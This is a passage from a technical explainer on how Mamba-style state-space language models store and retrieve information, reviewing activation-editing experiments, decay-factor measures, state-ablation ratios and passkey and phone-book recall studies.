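h' = h + |h · a| (b − a)

The absolute value ensures the edit pushes towards the new concept. The researchers applied the edit at every token of the prompt and in the middle half of the layers.

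In the simpler test, the model had to name a member of a category. For instance, if the model would have answered "Canada" when asked for a country, the edit replaced Canada with Brazil, and the edit succeeded if "Brazil" entered the five most likely next tokens. The harder test used two-step questions whose answers depend on an unstated concept. If a question asks for the first name of a physicist it describes but doesn't name, replacing Einstein with Newton should change the answer from "Albert" to "Isaac".

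These are the results of editing only the recurrent state:

| | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concept enters the top five | 290 of 446 | 258 of 335 | 662 of 728 | 489 of 621 |
| Two-step answer changes as requested | 1 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 16 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Requested two-step answer without an edit | 1 of 90 | 1 of 90 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Random edits of the same size never succeeded in the first test for Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 and rarely did for the others. Reversing the edit in Mamba-2 produced no successes either. So the directions affect the models' outputs, but the edit changed a substantial number of the answers that depended on the concept only in Mamba-3.

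Editing the activations passed between layers along with the state made the new concept even easier to elicit. It entered the top five in 333 of 335 trials for Mamba-2 and in all 621 for Nemotron. The two-step answers hardly benefited, with 6 of 90 correct for Mamba-2 and 1 of 90 for Nemotron. The models often produced the new concept itself, such as "Newton" instead of "Isaac", in 37 of 90 trials for Mamba-2, 73 for Nemotron and 74 for Mamba-3. Mamba-3 got none of the two-step answers right, although editing the state alone had produced 16 correct answers.

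A failed edit doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept when it answers normally. The edit may have been so strong that the new word displaced every other answer. Many of the questions were also too hard for these models, which answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly. But even among the 25 that Mamba-2 got right, the combined edit produced the requested answer only four times and the concept itself ten times. The figure for Mamba-1 is less informative because its two-step test edited the states of only 12 layers, compared with 33 in the naming test.

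Wang and Reid also deleted up to ten of the directions that their readout had identified in Mamba-2's state, at each token and in each of 33 layers. All 37 previously correct answers remained correct. Editing showed that the readable directions can influence the output, but these answers didn't require them. Each layer's state contains 655,360 numbers, so the same information may have survived in other directions or in layers that Wang and Reid didn't alter.

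The effect of an edit also varies between models. When Wang and Reid added a word to the state and prompted the model to name it, Nemotron named it in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101. Mamba-2 named it in only 4 of 99, even though its state was easy to read and the replacement edits had worked well.

### Measures that need no readout

Three other measures use neither classifiers nor derivative-based readouts. The first uses Mamba-2's decay factors α_t. Each layer has parallel heads with their own decay factors, and multiplying a head's factors since a token was read gives the fraction of that token's contribution that remains in that head.

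*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plots this product for the first token of a text. In three of the eight heads shown from one layer, decay left more than 99.7% of the token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. All the models except the smallest were nearly perfect at recalling a five-digit passkey from texts of up to 8,000 tokens, the length they were trained on. Beyond 16,000 tokens, the models recalled it poorly or not at all, even when it had appeared recently.

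Chen and colleagues explain this by interference. To retrieve the token at step s, a head multiplies the state by a reading vector C_t that ideally matches the vector B_s with which it wrote the token. The result is

α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t (C_t · B_s) x_s + contributions from all other tokens

The other contributions vanish only if their writing vectors are perpendicular to C_t, and a head with 128-dimensional vectors can have at most 128 that are mutually perpendicular. If the vectors were random and nothing decayed, the interference from n tokens would be about √(n/128) times as large as the signal. It would equal the signal after 128 tokens and be eight times as large after 8,192. Trained heads presumably reduce this interference by writing unimportant tokens weakly, but a token can remain in the state in full and still be hard to retrieve.

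An intervention by Chen and colleagues supports this account. They multiplied every α by 0.9999 and every B by 0.75 without retraining the model. It then deteriorated less on long texts but predicted short ones worse. If the model had been forgetting too much, faster decay should not have helped.

A small product does not prove that the network has forgotten a token either. Another head may still hold information about the token, or a later layer may have copied that information into its own state. The product also does not account for how strongly the head wrote the token, and it is exact only for linear updates like Mamba-2's. In a GRU, the old state also influences the candidate for the new state, so multiplying the gate values leaves out part of the old state's effect.

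The second measure is the change in output when the recurrent state is set to zero. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning*, used small Mamba modules to adjust Transformer language models and compared each module's normal output z_t with its output z_t⁰ when it processed the current token alone:

ρ_t = ‖z_t − z_t⁰‖ / ‖z_t‖

The average was 0.13 at position 1 and between 0.61 and 0.63 at positions 10, 100 and 1,000. The tests covered ten modules and five prompts for each of six combinations of model and dataset.

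This resembles the integration ratio described earlier, but measures the output rather than the state. It shows that earlier tokens affect what the module passes on, but not which tokens or how far back they were. A module that remembered only the last few tokens could produce the same plateau. Processing each token alone also removes the context that Mamba's short convolution provides, so some of the change may not come from the recurrent state.

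A large change in output isn't necessarily useful to the task. Dokme and Heck also trained versions of their system without recurrence. On one dataset with Llama 3.1, answer accuracy was 84.1 without recurrence and 83.3 with Mamba. The recurrent version did better in the other five comparisons, but its lead on the other dataset with Llama was only 0.6 points. A ρ of 0.6 can therefore accompany a very small benefit, although these comparisons don't show what the trained modules used, because the networks were trained separately.

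The third measure is behavioural recall, which tests whether the model can output the token when asked. When a purely recurrent network correctly outputs a random passkey, this proves that it stored the passkey and could use it. A classifier result cannot establish that the network could use what it stored. A failure is ambiguous because the passkey may be missing from the network's state or the network may be unable to read it.

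Recall over long distances also doesn't necessarily mean a large memory. The filler text in the passkey test is repetitive, so the state has little else to store. After further training on longer texts, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model retrieved the passkey from 256,000 tokens with near-perfect accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the maximum length for reliable recall grew exponentially with the size of the state, which they attributed to the small amount of information in the text. The same model might fail after far fewer tokens if each one were random and potentially important.

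### When recall fails: lost content or failed reading

Yarden and colleagues tried to find out which of these explains Mamba's failures in their phone-book study, in which the prompt names the person before the list begins. Putting the word "target" before the relevant entry improved both recall and the accuracy of classifiers trained on the state. This suggests that the entry was poorly stored without the marker, but they treated the classifier results only as a correlation and then intervened.

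They changed the step size, which controls both writing and forgetting in a Mamba-2 layer. For each prompt, they ran the model with and without the word "target" and recorded the step sizes at the ten digits of the relevant phone number. They then inserted the step sizes from the version with "target" into the version without it, and accuracy rose almost to the level of prompts with the word. Doing the reverse lowered accuracy on prompts with the word to the level of prompts without it.

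Multiplying the original step sizes at these digits by a large enough constant made recall nearly perfect, and reducing them brought it close to zero. The researchers had to know in advance where the right number was, so this intervention helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical way to fix it.

All these edits changed how the model stored the number and left its later reading mechanism unchanged, so reading must have worked well enough when the stored trace was strong. The main fault on these prompts was in storing the number, rather than a lack of room in the state or a simple failure to read it.

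Other experiments suggest that the model wrote the number too weakly because it identified the right entry only after many of the layers where stronger writing would have helped. Yarden and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the relevant entry from the others, using the vectors that each layer receives. With the word "target", the classifiers could do this after one or two layers. Without it, they needed nearly ten layers to reach their full accuracy, and the step sizes began to distinguish the entries only several layers after that. When the researchers replaced step sizes in progressively more layers, starting from the first, most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers.

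The distinction between lost and unread content isn't always sharp, though. A weakly written number may still be in the state, where a classifier that rescales its input could find it, while the model's own reading vector retrieves mostly interference. Strengthening the number would then fix the problem, but a better reading mechanism could too. To separate the two, one could copy the complete recurrent state from the end of a marked phone book into the unmarked run, just before the final request. If accuracy rose to the level of the marked run, the difference would lie in what the model had stored. If it didn't, the model would also be reading the state differently.

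The results may not apply when the question comes after the phone book. The model then has to keep every entry, because any of them might be the answer, and the size of the state can become a limit. Increasing the step size for every number wouldn't solve that, since each strong write erases more of what the state already contains.
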